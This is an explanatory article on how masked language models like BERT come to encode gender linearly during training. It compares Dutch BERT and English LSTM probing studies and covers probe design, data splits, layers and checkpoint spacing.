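# How Gender Becomes Linearly Encoded While a Masked Language Model Is Trained

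## What does it mean for a language model to encode gender linearly?

A masked language model is a neural network that learns a language by predicting words hidden from a text, using the words on both sides of each gap. The best-known example is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. The model represents every word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and training gradually changes these vectors. They start out random and hold no information about gender. By the end of training, a flat boundary separates the vectors of female words such as "mother" from those of male words such as "uncle", which is what researchers mean when they say that the model encodes gender linearly.

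Two studies in particular have followed this change during training. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) tracked an English recurrent model, an older design that processes text one word at a time. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on about 26 million words from books and examined it at intervals.

### From hidden words to vectors

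BERT's vocabulary holds 30,000 word pieces, with common words kept whole and rarer words split into parts. Its training procedure comes from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). A program picks 15% of the pieces in each stretch of text at random. It replaces 80% of these with a marker that stands for a gap, swaps another 10% for random pieces and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The procedure uses this mixture because the marker never occurs in the texts people later give the model, so training on gaps alone would create a mismatch.

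For each chosen position, the model outputs a probability for every piece in the vocabulary. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right piece, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (110 million numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions) to lower the loss. Each adjustment is called a step, and one full pass through the training text is called an epoch.

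The model is trained without labels for which words are female, but information about gender can help it predict hidden words. When "her" is hidden in "My aunt has lost her keys", a model has a lower loss if it gives "her" a higher probability than "his". It can do so reliably only if some information about "aunt" reaches the hidden position.

The model carries that information in vectors. It stores one vector for each word piece, the input embedding, which is the same in every sentence. It adds to it a vector for the piece's position and another for the segment of text the piece belongs to. Each of the twelve layers then recomputes the vector at every position by mixing in information from positions to the left and right, in proportions that depend on the words present. The last layer produces the contextual embedding, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base.

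The Dutch word *haar* can mean "her" or "hair", and it has a single input embedding for both. Its contextual embedding in a sentence about an aunt will differ from the one in a sentence about a barber. Van der Wal and colleagues fit their classifiers to input embeddings, while Klein and colleagues use contextual embeddings from the final layer. So "uncle" is one point in the English study, while its Dutch counterpart *oom* has a point for each occurrence.

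### A boundary, a direction and a score

Suppose a model represented each word as a vector of only two numbers, and four gendered words had the invented values below.

| Word | Vector | Gender score |
|---|---|---|
| mother | (1, 3) | −2 |
| aunt | (3, 5) | −2 |
| father | (3, 1) | +2 |
| uncle | (5, 3) | +2 |
| plumber | (4, 3) | +1 |

On a graph, "mother" and "aunt" lie above the diagonal line where the two numbers are equal, and "father" and "uncle" lie below it. The two groups are linearly separable because a straight line divides them. No straight line could divide them if the female words were at two opposite corners of a square and the male words were at the other two.

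The gender direction, written *w*, is the arrow at right angles to the boundary. Here it is (1, −1), and it points to the male side. A word's gender score is its projection onto *w*: multiply each number in the word's vector by the matching number in *w*, and add the products. For "plumber" this gives 4 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 1. "Plumber" played no part in drawing the boundary, yet it has a score, and the score is positive. A researcher would read it as male, though half as strongly as "father". (Dividing by the length of *w* would turn the score into a distance. The sign and the ranking of the words stay the same either way.)

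Separating the female words from the male ones requires combining both numbers, because "aunt" and "father" have the same first number, and "mother" and "uncle" have the same second number.

The arithmetic is the same in BERT-base, with 768 numbers instead of two. Unlike the diagonal, the best boundary may not pass through the zero point, so the classifier that Klein and colleagues use, a support vector machine, adds a constant *b*. It assigns a vector **x** to the male class when ⟨*w*, **x**⟩ + *b* is above zero, where ⟨*w*, **x**⟩ is the sum of products just described. Their gender score leaves out *b*, so if *b* is not zero, a word close to the boundary can fall on one side of it but have a score with the opposite sign.

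When each vector has 768 numbers, a flat boundary can split almost any few dozen vectors into any two groups, even groups chosen at random. Separating the words used to fit the boundary is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes gender, so researchers test whether the classifier also sorts words it was not fitted on. A linear classifier trained this way on the vectors of a frozen model is called a linear probe, and "the model encodes gender linearly" is shorthand for "a linear probe recovers gender from unseen words with high accuracy". Linear encoding in this sense does not imply that the model uses the information.

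### Which gender?

Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother", "aunt", "father" and "uncle". A word has it even when it refers to nobody in particular. In "Every son loves his parents", an example from Cao and Daumé's *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019), "son" refers to no actual person but still takes "his". Referential gender is the gender of the person a word refers to in a given sentence. "Cousin" has no lexical gender in English, but in "My cousin has lost her keys" it refers to a woman. A stereotypical association is weaker than either. Cao and Daumé note that many speakers who hear "My cousin is a librarian" infer that the cousin is female, although neither noun has lexical gender.

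Dutch also has grammatical gender, which linguists generally hold that English lacks. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that determine the form of the words around them, such as articles and adjectives. The standard language of the Netherlands has two classes, common nouns with the article *de* and neuter nouns with *het*. The old masculine and feminine classes have merged into the common class. Kraaikamp (2012), in *The Semantics of the Dutch Gender System*, gives an example in which a noun's grammatical gender differs from its lexical gender: *Het meisje ging snel naar school, want ze was te laat* ("The girl left for school quickly, because she was late"). *Meisje* is grammatically neuter, so it takes *het*, but its lexical gender is female, as is the person it refers to, so the pronoun is *ze* ("she"). Terms vary in the linguistic literature, and Kraaikamp uses "lexical gender"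 for the noun's class, which is called grammatical gender here.

The terms vary in the machine-learning literature too. Klein and colleagues describe the labels in their training data as grammatical gender, but their word list labels one of *jongetje* ("little boy") and *meisje* male and the other female, even though both are neuter. Similarly, *oom* and *tante* ("aunt") both take *de*. The probe learns lexical gender from such pairs.

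These distinctions matter for profession nouns. Many Dutch ones, such as *loodgieter* ("plumber"), were historically masculine but are now used for everyone. Others have a separate female form made with a suffix, as in *verpleegster* beside *verpleger* ("nurse"), and the suffix gives the word a lexical gender. Speakers in Flanders use the female forms more than speakers in the Netherlands do. In *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"), a test sentence from the Dutch study, the referential gender is female, the stereotypical association is male, and the noun in its present-day use has no lexical gender. A probe trained on words like *moeder* and *oom* will still return a score for *loodgieter*, but its training doesn't determine what that score measures.

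*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim of linear encoding is well defined only for a particular model, a particular place in the model, a particular definition of the property and a particular dataset. It notes that one study of "gender" turned "king" into "queen", while another looked at sentences about nurses. Its most telling example is a model trained on records of the board game Othello. When researchers trained linear probes on this model to tell black pieces from white, accuracy was 62–75%. Changing only the labels, so that the probes had to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, raised accuracy to 99%.

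Careful labelling does not remove the difficulty altogether. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) aimed at referential and lexical gender in Czech, Slovak and Polish, but found it infeasible to disentangle the effects of the different kinds of gender completely.

### Where the gender direction came from

The idea of a gender direction is older than BERT. In 2013 researchers noticed regular patterns in the differences between a recurrent model's word vectors. For example, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues turned this observation into a measurement in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). They used static word embeddings, which give each word a single vector whatever the sentence. Each vector had 300 numbers learned from Google News articles. Schmidt had independently identified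 gender bias in word vectors.

Their method needs no classifier. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because some words have other meanings (as in "to grandfather a regulation"). So they computed the principal components of the differences, which are the directions that account for most of the variation among them. A single component accounted for most of that variation, and they named it the gender direction. Projecting an occupation's vector onto a direction like this gives the occupation a score, as with "plumber" above.

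Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested how well single pairs of words capture gender. Crowd workers supplied 100 words that are gendered by definition and 100 that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". Classifying each word by whether its vector lay closer to "she" or to "he" matched the crowd's labels for 92% of the first set and 89% of the second. In these embeddings, a direction drawn from two pronouns therefore picked up stereotypes almost as well as definitions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure only one of the two. However, these were the words that came to the crowd's mind most often. Across occupations in general, the correlation between the *she*–*he* projection and the crowd's ratings of stereotype was a more modest 0.51.

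Later studies mostly replaced the subtraction with a fitted boundary and kept the projection. Van der Wal and colleagues use the projection to distinguish a model's representation of gender from gender bias, since both are often called "bias". The score of "mother" is part of the representation of gender that any competent model of English needs. Gender bias occurs when the model extends that representation to words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse" or "carpenter".

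All of these studies sort words into two classes. Van der Wal and colleagues call their female-to-male axis "an unfortunate simplification" and attribute it to their reliance on existing tools. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, also treat gender as binary in their experiments on BERT, so that they can compare their results with earlier ones. Klein and colleagues label female as 0 and male as 1 without comment. Besides its social consequence, this choice makes projections near zero hard to interpret. Every vector has a projection onto the axis, including those of "they" and "table", and a value near zero could mean that a word is neutral, that it leans female in some contexts and male in others, or that gender doesn't apply to it.

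### Why follow the model during training

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Some developers publish many checkpoints for each model. *LensLapse* (2026) reports that the Pythia collection has 154 intermediate checkpoints for each of 16 models. But most research on the inner workings of language models examines only the fully trained model.

The finished model does not show the order in which it learned things. In the English model, "nurse" and "receptionist" both end up strongly female, and only the checkpoints show that "nurse" got there earlier. Overall measures of progress can also miss changes during training. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, cites work in which the loss curve was smooth even though individual skills improved abruptly. Researchers could see these jumps once they split the loss by type of example. The paper also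 cites evidence that intermediate checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what a model will finally memorise.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for collecting this kind of evidence. Researchers may want to explain the learning process itself, or to use changes between checkpoints to decide between rival accounts of the final model. Work on gender does some of both. It needs checkpoints that are close together when the model is changing quickly, because a gradual change and a sudden one look the same if the checkpoints are too far apart. Van der Wal and colleagues trained their model for 40 epochs but saved it most often during the first epoch, when its behaviour changed fastest.

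## How is gender encoding measured at each checkpoint?

At each checkpoint, researchers load the saved weights, run sentences with gendered words through the frozen model, and collect the vectors it computes for those words. They fit a linear probe to some of the words, test it on the rest, and record its accuracy and the gender direction *w*. They fit a new probe at each checkpoint because training changes the vectors, so a boundary that fits one checkpoint may not fit another. Van der Wal and colleagues used this procedure with their English recurrent model, and Klein and colleagues adapted it to BERT.

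### The model and its text

Klein and colleagues took their 26 million words from the 508 books in SoNaR-500, a corpus of contemporary written Dutch. They used 80% of the text for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and kept each book whole within one of these sets. Male and female words were not equally common in the books, and the researchers left this imbalance in place to see what a model would learn from ordinary text. They trained for 100 epochs and saved checkpoints along the way.

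Training a model from scratch was much more work than downloading a finished Dutch one, but finished models usually come without checkpoints, and it is hard to tell which texts their associations came from. This model's associations can only have come from the 508 books.

### From sentences to labelled vectors

At each checkpoint, Klein and colleagues extract final-layer vectors for up to 200 occurrences of each gendered word in the training corpus. The cap stops very common words from dominating the data and keeps the numbers of female and male vectors close. They label each vector female or male to match its word.

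BERT's vocabulary splits some words into pieces, each with its own vector. If it splits *schoondochter* ("daughter-in-law") into *schoon* and *dochter*, the occurrence has two vectors. Klein and colleagues average them number by number, so the vectors (1, 4) and (3, 2) would become (2, 3). *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) followed nine linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, through the training of an English BERT. It keeps a separate vector for each piece and gives each piece the label of the whole word. That would be awkward for gender, since *schoon* would count as female in *schoondochter* and as male in *schoonzoon* ("son-in-law").

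The text of the Dutch paper mentions 60 word pairs, but its table of words and counts lists 31 pairs, or 62 words. These have 5,170 male and 4,798 female occurrences, so a probe that always predicted "male" would be right 52% of the time.

Forty of the 62 words reach the cap of 200 occurrences and together make up 80% of the data. By contrast, *peetmoeder* ("godmother") has three occurrences, *ms* and *stiefdochter* ("stepdaughter") have six each, and *barones* ("baroness") has eight. Rare words can be a problem for this method. Van der Wal and colleagues excluded "guy" and "gal" from the words that define their gender direction because the results were better without them, and they suspected low frequency was the reason. In the Dutch study, the rare words probably do little harm because a word with three occurrences has little influence on the boundary. They also have little effect on the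 accuracy, where *koningin* ("queen") counts 25 times as much as *barones*.

Klein and colleagues dropped some of the most frequent gendered words in Dutch because they are ambiguous. *Zij* means both "she" and "they", and *haar* means both "her" and "hair". Dropping them also removed their masculine counterparts, so the list has no equivalent of "he" and "she", "him" and "her" or "his" and "her". SoNaR's part-of-speech tags could have told the two meanings apart, but Klein and colleagues chose not to rely on them. Both meanings of *haar* start from the same input embedding, so even a correctly tagged "her" might carry traces of "hair", which would add variation unrelated to gender.

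The exclusion is not quite complete, because the list retains *zijzelf* as the partner of *hijzelf* ("himself"), with 167 occurrences. *Zijzelf* can mean "she herself" or "they themselves", so some of those occurrences may have the wrong label.

### Fitting the boundary

The probe is a linear support vector machine, a type of classifier that Cortes and Vapnik described in 1995. Many flat boundaries may separate two groups of vectors, and this method looks for the one with the widest empty strip, or margin, on either side. Real data rarely separate perfectly, so the method also allows errors at a price. Write *y*ᵢ = +1 if occurrence *i* is male and −1 if it is female. The standard method then finds the *w* and *b* that minimise

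½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σᵢ max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ(⟨*w*, **x**ᵢ⟩ + *b*)).

The first term is half the squared length of *w*. The width of the margin is 2/‖*w*‖, so a shorter *w* means a wider margin. The second term sums the hinge loss over all occurrences. This loss is zero for a vector on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, and it grows steadily as the vector moves into the margin and across the boundary. The researcher sets the constant *C*, which determines how heavily errors are weighted relative to the width of the margin.

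In the previous section's invented example, "mother" was at (1, 3), "aunt" at (3, 5), "father" at (3, 1) and "uncle" at (5, 3). With *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0, their scores are −2, −2, +2 and +2. All hinge losses are zero, and the first term is 1. With *w* = (½, −½), the boundary stays the same, but the scores become −1, −1, +1 and +1. The hinge losses are still zero, and the first term falls to ¼. If *C* is 1, no other choice gives a lower total, and the margin is about 2.8 wide.

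Suppose an occurrence of "lady" has the vector (4, 2), halfway between "father" and "uncle", so no straight line can put it on the female side and both of them on the male side. Under the same *w* its score is +1, so its hinge loss is 2 and it adds 2*C* to the total. Such outliers would pull the boundary towards them if *C* were large, but would have little effect if it were small. Klein and colleagues do not report their value of *C*, which anyone repeating the study would need to know.

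As before, the sign of ⟨*w*, **x**⟩ + *b* gives the class, and the gender score leaves out the intercept *b*. The size of this score is hard to compare between checkpoints because the method scales *w* so that vectors on the edge of the margin come out at +1 or −1 once *b* is added, however wide the margin is. If the female and male vectors moved twice as far apart, *w* would become half as long, and the scores could stay the same. A rise in a word's score between epoch 10 and epoch 50 is therefore weak evidence that the word has become more male. The score's sign does not depend on the scale, and Klein and colleagues use only the sign when they later score professions in test sentences.

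### Testing on words the probe has not seen

How researchers split the data between fitting and testing matters more here than the details of the classifier. If they split the 9,968 vectors at random, with 80% for fitting, about 160 occurrences of *moeder* ("mother") would go into the fitting data and about 40 into the test data. Occurrences of one word tend to have similar vectors, so the probe could classify those 40 correctly without finding anything that *moeder* shares with *tante* ("aunt"). With 768 dimensions and only 62 words, it could do the same for every word on the list.

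Klein and colleagues avoid this with a word-grouped split, which keeps all occurrences of a word together. They divide the words into five groups of about twelve. They fit the probe on four groups and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each group has served once as the test. Every word then contributes to the accuracy, but only through probes fitted without it. (The language model itself saw all these words during training. They are new only to the probe.)

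Five fits produce five versions of *w*, and Klein and colleagues do not say which fit the gender direction comes from. Researchers commonly fit the probe once more on all the words. If Klein and colleagues did this, the reported accuracy and direction come from different probes, though the probes should be similar.

The split treats each spelling as a separate word, so *moeder* can be in the fitting data while *grootmoeder* ("grandmother"), *schoonmoeder* ("mother-in-law"), *stiefmoeder* ("stepmother") and *peetmoeder* are in the test data. Together with similar families for *vader* ("father"), *zoon* ("son") and *dochter* ("daughter"), these words make up 18 of the 62 on the list. A probe might classify *schoonmoeder* correctly because its vector resembles that of *moeder*, which is easier than recognising *non* ("nun") or *tante*. Keeping each family on one side of the split would make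 the test stricter. Other pairs could cause errors, such as *koning* ("king") and *koningin*, where one word contains the other but has the opposite label. The net effect on accuracy is hard to guess.

The English study is more exposed to this problem. Van der Wal and colleagues added capitalised and plural forms to their list of 82 pairs. They describe an 80/20 split but don't say whether they kept variants of a word together, so the classifier could have been trained on "son" and tested on "sons". Repeated occurrences of the same word cannot leak between the two parts, because each word has a single input embedding.

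The number of words also limits how precise the accuracy can be. If the 9,968 Dutch vectors were independent, the standard deviation of a chance-level accuracy would be only about half a percentage point. If all occurrences of a word fell on the same side of the boundary, there would in effect be 62 results, and the standard deviation would be about six points. The actual value is somewhere in between. This uncertainty hardly matters once accuracy is above 90%, but at the earliest checkpoints a few points above chance may be noise.

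### Which layer?

A probe can test for gender in any of BERT-base's thirteen sets of vectors, which are the input embeddings and the outputs of the twelve layers. The best support for using the final layer comes from Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025). *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* measured how easily a probe could extract gender from each layer of several finished models, using 396,347 short biographies labelled with their subjects' gender. For comparison, it ran the same test on models with random weights. In every model, gender was easiest to extract from the final layer.

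The gender signal did not rise steadily through the layers below that peak. It was weak in the first layers of BERT-base but strong from the start in BERT-large. In all the models it then weakened, falling below its level in the random networks at a layer near the end, before it recovered. Someone who probed only that layer could conclude that the model hardly encodes gender. The result applies only partly to the Dutch study, because the gender of a person in a biography is referential gender and the Dutch probe learns lexical gender.

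The most informative layer can also change during training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used a probe that takes a weighted average of all layers, instead of reading one layer chosen in advance. The weights are fitted together with the boundary, and they show how deep in the model the information is. *Subspace Chronicles* reports that, for all nine properties, the weight was concentrated in the lower half of the model between steps 100 and 1,000 and moved upwards until about step 10,000. Over the next several hundred thousand steps, the properties settled at different depths.

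Gender was not one of the nine, but if it follows the same course, a probe on the final layer will date the encoding too late, because the information appears in lower layers first. A weighted average of the layers avoids this but makes directions harder to compare, since *w* at two checkpoints would refer to two different mixtures of layers. Probing each layer separately avoids both problems but takes more computation. Klein and colleagues recommend a layer-by-layer analysis for another reason. They suspect that the final layer mixes the gender signalled by a suffix with the gender stereotypically associated with a profession, and that looking at other layers might separate the two.

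### Which classifier?

The choice of linear classifier seems to matter little. Van der Wal and colleagues used one type to measure accuracy and another, a support vector machine fitted to only 18 words, to obtain the gender direction. The two classifiers' boundaries correlated very strongly.

A nonlinear classifier can draw a curved boundary, so it might detect gender at an earlier checkpoint. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) analyzes when this would help, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of one class gets a higher score than one of the other class, where 0.5 is chance. If the vectors lie on a curved surface, a linear probe can measure only the straight-line distance between the classes, which limits its AUC however far apart they are along the surface. Nonlinear probes do not have this limit. But a curved boundary has no single perpendicular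 direction, so a nonlinear probe would not give a *w* to track. It would also test whether gender is encoded at all, rather than whether it is encoded linearly.

Nonlinear probes cannot compensate for examples that contain no gender information. Hai and Li call the share of examples that do contain it the purity, α. They model the vectors as two bell-shaped clusters a distance *s* apart (in units of the spread within a cluster), with the neutral examples centred halfway between them. The best possible AUC is then

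α²Φ(*s*/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term covers comparisons between two gendered examples, the second covers those between a gendered and a neutral one, and the third covers those between two neutral ones, which can only be guesses. When every example mentions gender, α is 1 and only the first term remains. In their experiments on six language models, the AUC was then close to 1.0. They describe the same probe on the same model falling to 0.70 on a corpus where about seven in ten sentences had no gender marker.

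The Dutch probe has an easy task because every word on its list is gendered. Such a list is suitable for finding out when a model begins to separate female from male words, but accuracy on it does not show how well the probe would work on running text, where most words have no gender.

### How far apart should the checkpoints be?

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely a study can date a change. If accuracy is at chance at one checkpoint and high at the next, even a better probe cannot show when between them the change happened. The date also depends on how onset is defined. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which studies how a language model comes to encode moral content, defines onset as the first checkpoint where accuracy, averaged over all layers, reaches 0.70. A threshold of 0.60 could give an earlier date for the same curve. Klein and colleagues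 report accuracy by epoch but give neither the number of checkpoints nor their exact spacing.

Epochs are also a poor unit for comparing studies. One epoch covered about 90 million words for the English model and about 21 million words of distinct text for the Dutch model. Klein and colleagues cut the Dutch text into overlapping chunks, so their model may have processed many of those words more than once per epoch. An encoding that appears in epoch 3 of the English model and one that appears in epoch 12 of the Dutch model could have formed after similar amounts of text.

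Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released the largest public set of BERT checkpoints in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained BERT-base 25 times from different random starting weights, for two million steps each. For each of five runs, they published 28 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and one every 100,000 steps after that. The first checkpoint, at 1% of training, is still too late to capture early learning on many tasks. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed these checkpoints and found that performance on those tasks had already stabilised by then.

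*Subspace Chronicles* therefore repeated the beginning of training from the same five sets of starting weights, saving 29 earlier checkpoints for each. It saved the model at step 10, then every 100 steps up to 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. The steepest improvement was between steps 1,000 and 10,000, entirely before the first public checkpoint. Repeating 40,000 steps took about 50 hours, a small fraction of the full run.

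The original training text was not public, so *Subspace Chronicles* used a similar collection for its new runs. Probe performance in these runs matched the official checkpoints where the two series overlapped. The probe directions matched less closely, and the paper treats the two series' directions at step 20,000 as not comparable. Someone who repeated this for gender could join the two accuracy curves, but could not take a change in *w* at the join as evidence of a change during training.

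### What newer checkpoints would allow

Several newer collections have more checkpoints, but the spacing between checkpoints differs widely across collections. The table compares these collections with the two BERT series. Pythia and OLMo 2 predict each word from the words before it, unlike masked language models, so each word's vector contains no information from later words.

| Models | Words used for prediction | First checkpoint after training begins | Later checkpoints |
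|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs, public series | both sides | step 20,000 | every 20,000 steps, then every 100,000 |
| MultiBERTs, repeated early training | both sides | step 10 | every 100 steps, then every 1,000 |
| Ettin encoders | both sides | 8.5 billion tokens | every 8.5 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 1B, extra early series | left side only | step 1,000 | every 1,000 steps up to 36,000 |
| Pythia | left side only | before step 1,000 | every 1,000 steps up to 143,000 |

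The Ettin suite is the most useful of these for research on masked models. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained six pairs of models, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on about two trillion tokens (words or word pieces). In each pair, one model fills in hidden words and the other predicts the next word, but both have the same size, training data and training recipe. Each model has 236 checkpoints, and the training text is available in the order in which the models processed it.

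Ettin's checkpoints are evenly spaced, which makes them unsuitable for finding when gender first becomes linearly separable. The English recurrent model processed about 3.6 billion words in all 40 epochs, and an Ettin model has processed more than twice that amount by its first checkpoint. If gender emerges after a similar amount of text, the encoding will be complete before that checkpoint. The series could show whether the gender direction keeps changing over a very long training run, and whether model size or the type of prediction makes a difference. Researchers could also examine exactly which texts a model processed between two checkpoints. So far, Weller and colleagues have tested only which pronouns the models predict, without probing for gender during training. To study onset, someone would have to repeat training on the first 8.5 billion tokens and save checkpoints more often, as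 Müller-Eberstein and colleagues did for BERT.

The main run of OLMo 2 1B has only six checkpoints before step 30,000, according to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026). The study therefore also used an additional series from the model's developers, which starts from the same weights and has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Because it had found that models acquire bias mostly early in training, it used the first 20 checkpoints of the main runs and sampled the rest at intervals of 5%. Pythia had closely spaced early checkpoints from the outset. Its 154 checkpoints run to step 143,000, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), so about eleven of them fall in the first 1,000 steps. The study also reports that the published Pythia 1B checkpoint at step 116,000 is faulty. A sudden jump at a single checkpoint may therefore be caused by a bad file.

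Fewer intermediate checkpoints are available for languages other than English. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) uses public ones from two French models, the masked language model CamemBERTv2 and CamemBERTaV2, which learns to identify replaced words in a text. French would be a good comparison with Dutch because it sorts nouns for objects into masculine and feminine, which Dutch does not do systematically. Researchers could fit one probe to those nouns and another to words like "mother" and "uncle", and see whether grammatical and lexical gender become separable at the same point in training.

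Late checkpoints also need attention, even though most of the change comes early. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences about 923 professions, using 29 checkpoints of BERT and 62 of RoBERTa, a related model. The ratio of the two probabilities kept fluctuating for every profession after the loss had levelled off. BERT models that differed only in their random seed also gave considerably different scores for individual professions, with a correlation of about 0.60. Tang and Jiang measured predictions rather than probe results, and a gender direction fitted to thousands of vectors may well be steadier. Still, their findings are a reason to train several models and average over neighbouring checkpoints before interpreting a single word's score. Van der Wal and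 colleagues trained three models with different seeds, while Klein and colleagues report on one.

A checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from a model whose training was planned to end there. Training programs usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, towards the end of a run, and this tends to improve the model. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained fully on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points of a 160-billion-token run, and the checkpoints consistently did worse. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* corrects for this by training each of its checkpoints on a further 50 billion tokens while the learning rate falls to zero. This makes sense for judging how good a model would have been if training had stopped early, but it would be a mistake for dating the emergence of gender, because the extra training could create the separation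 that the probe is supposed to date.

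## When does gender become linearly separable?

In the Dutch BERT, the probe's accuracy on unseen words starts at chance, about 0.50, and passes 0.68 by the end of epoch 2. It plateaus just above 0.92 at about epoch 20 and rises only slightly over the remaining 80 epochs. Klein and colleagues conclude that gender becomes clearly linearly separable around epoch 20, and that BERT encodes gender more gradually than the English recurrent model, whose accuracy levelled off at epoch 3.

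The rise in linear separability ends at epoch 20, but other definitions of onset give much earlier dates for the same curve. The comparison with the English model is also weaker than it looks because it measures training in epochs.

### The English model and its curve

Van der Wal and colleagues trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent model that carries a running summary of the text from each word to the next. They took the design and the English Wikipedia text from Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), whose *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* tested whether such networks learn grammatical agreement between distant words. The vocabulary contains the 50,000 most frequent words, without splitting them into smaller pieces. Van der Wal and colleagues changed the design to use the same vectors for reading and predicting words, so each word has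 only one fixed vector to examine. They trained three models with different random seeds for 40 epochs each.

At each checkpoint, a linear probe was fitted to the input embeddings of 82 word pairs. Of these, 39 are basic pairs and the rest are capitalised or plural forms. The probe's accuracy on the test words, averaged over the three models, rose gradually to about 85% by the end of epoch 1 and settled at about 93% after epoch 3.

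The test set was a fifth of roughly 160 words, or about 33, so each word accounts for three percentage points. The difference between 85% and 93% is only two or three words per model. Averaging over three models makes the curve steadier, but epoch 3 is still only an approximate estimate of when the plateau begins.

Van der Wal and colleagues' figure of about 90 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) per epoch is slightly too high. According to Gulordava and colleagues, 90 million is the size of the whole collection, which they divided 8 to 1 between training and validation. Each epoch therefore covers about 80 million tokens, and all 40 epochs cover about 3.2 billion rather than 3.6 billion.

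### Formation, consolidation and specialisation

Van der Wal and colleagues divided the English model's training into three phases, based partly on accuracy and partly on where in the embeddings the gender information was. Each embedding has 650 numbers. At every checkpoint, they looked for the one that best separated female from male words by itself and checked whether it was the same one as at other checkpoints.

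During the formation phase, which lasts for about the first 30% of epoch 1, the best number keeps changing, and none of the early candidates is the final one. In the consolidation phase, the best number stays the same while the rest of the embedding space gradually reorganises around it. The specialisation phase begins after about three epochs, when the probe's accuracy has levelled off. Van der Wal and colleagues say the model then amplifies the gender signals it has already formed.

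The boundary at 30% of epoch 1 therefore has a clear criterion, but it concerns where gender is encoded, and the full probe's accuracy was already rising before that point. The boundary between consolidation and specialisation is less definite. *Taking a Step Back* (van der Wal, 2026), a doctoral thesis that returns to the experiment, lists consolidation as ending with epoch 1 and specialisation as starting after epoch 3, which leaves epochs 2 and 3 in neither phase.

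The thesis acknowledges that, like most studies of training, it identifies phases by heuristic or qualitative judgement. It mentions that researchers could be more systematic by setting thresholds for the main measurements in advance, or by fitting a hidden Markov model, which treats the measurements as the output of a few unobserved states and estimates when training passed from one state to the next. Nobody has established which method works best for something like gender. The three phases are a useful description of the English model, but they are weak evidence that gender must develop in three stages.

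### Does BERT encode gender more gradually?

Klein and colleagues base their claim on epochs. Their Dutch model took about 20 epochs to reach its plateau, about 6.7 times as many as the English model's three.

The Dutch training set is much smaller, however, at 20.8 million words. Counting each word once per epoch, the Dutch model needed 416 million words over twenty epochs, only 1.7 times the 240 million that the English model needed over three. The English total would be 270 million using van der Wal and colleagues' figure of 90 million words per epoch.

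The two models also learn from different numbers of predictions. The LSTM predicts every word from the words before it, so 240 million words give about 240 million predictions. BERT learns only from the positions selected for prediction. Klein and colleagues do not report what share they selected, but if they kept the standard 15%, 416 million words gave about 62 million predictions. In that case, the Dutch BERT reached its plateau after about a quarter as many predictions as the English LSTM.

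The number of predictions depends on how much the text windows overlap. Klein and colleagues cut the text into windows of at most 512 word pieces, with "an overlap (stride) of 384". If neighbouring windows share 384 pieces, each window starts 128 pieces after the previous one, and a piece in the middle of a book appears in 512 ÷ 128 = 4 windows. The model then processes nearly every piece four times per epoch, and the number of predictions rises to about 250 million. But "stride" can also mean the distance between the starts of neighbouring windows. In that case, a piece appears in 512 ÷ 384 ≈ 1.33 windows on average, and the total is about 83 million predictions.

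The table shows how much the comparison depends on the unit.

| Unit of training | English LSTM at epoch 3 | Dutch BERT at epoch 20 | Dutch amount ÷ English amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 3 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Share of the whole run | 7.5% | 20% | 2.7 |
| Words of text, counted once per epoch | 240 million | 416 million | 1.7 |
| Words processed, if each is in four windows | 240 million | 1,664 million | 6.9 |
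| Predictions, if each word is in one window | 240 million | 62 million | 0.26 |
| Predictions, if each word is in four windows | 240 million | 250 million | 1.04 |

These figures count each word as one piece. BERT splits some words into several, so the true Dutch totals of pieces and predictions are somewhat higher. Converting the figures to steps would also be useful, because the weights change once per step, but Klein and colleagues do not give the number of windows per step.

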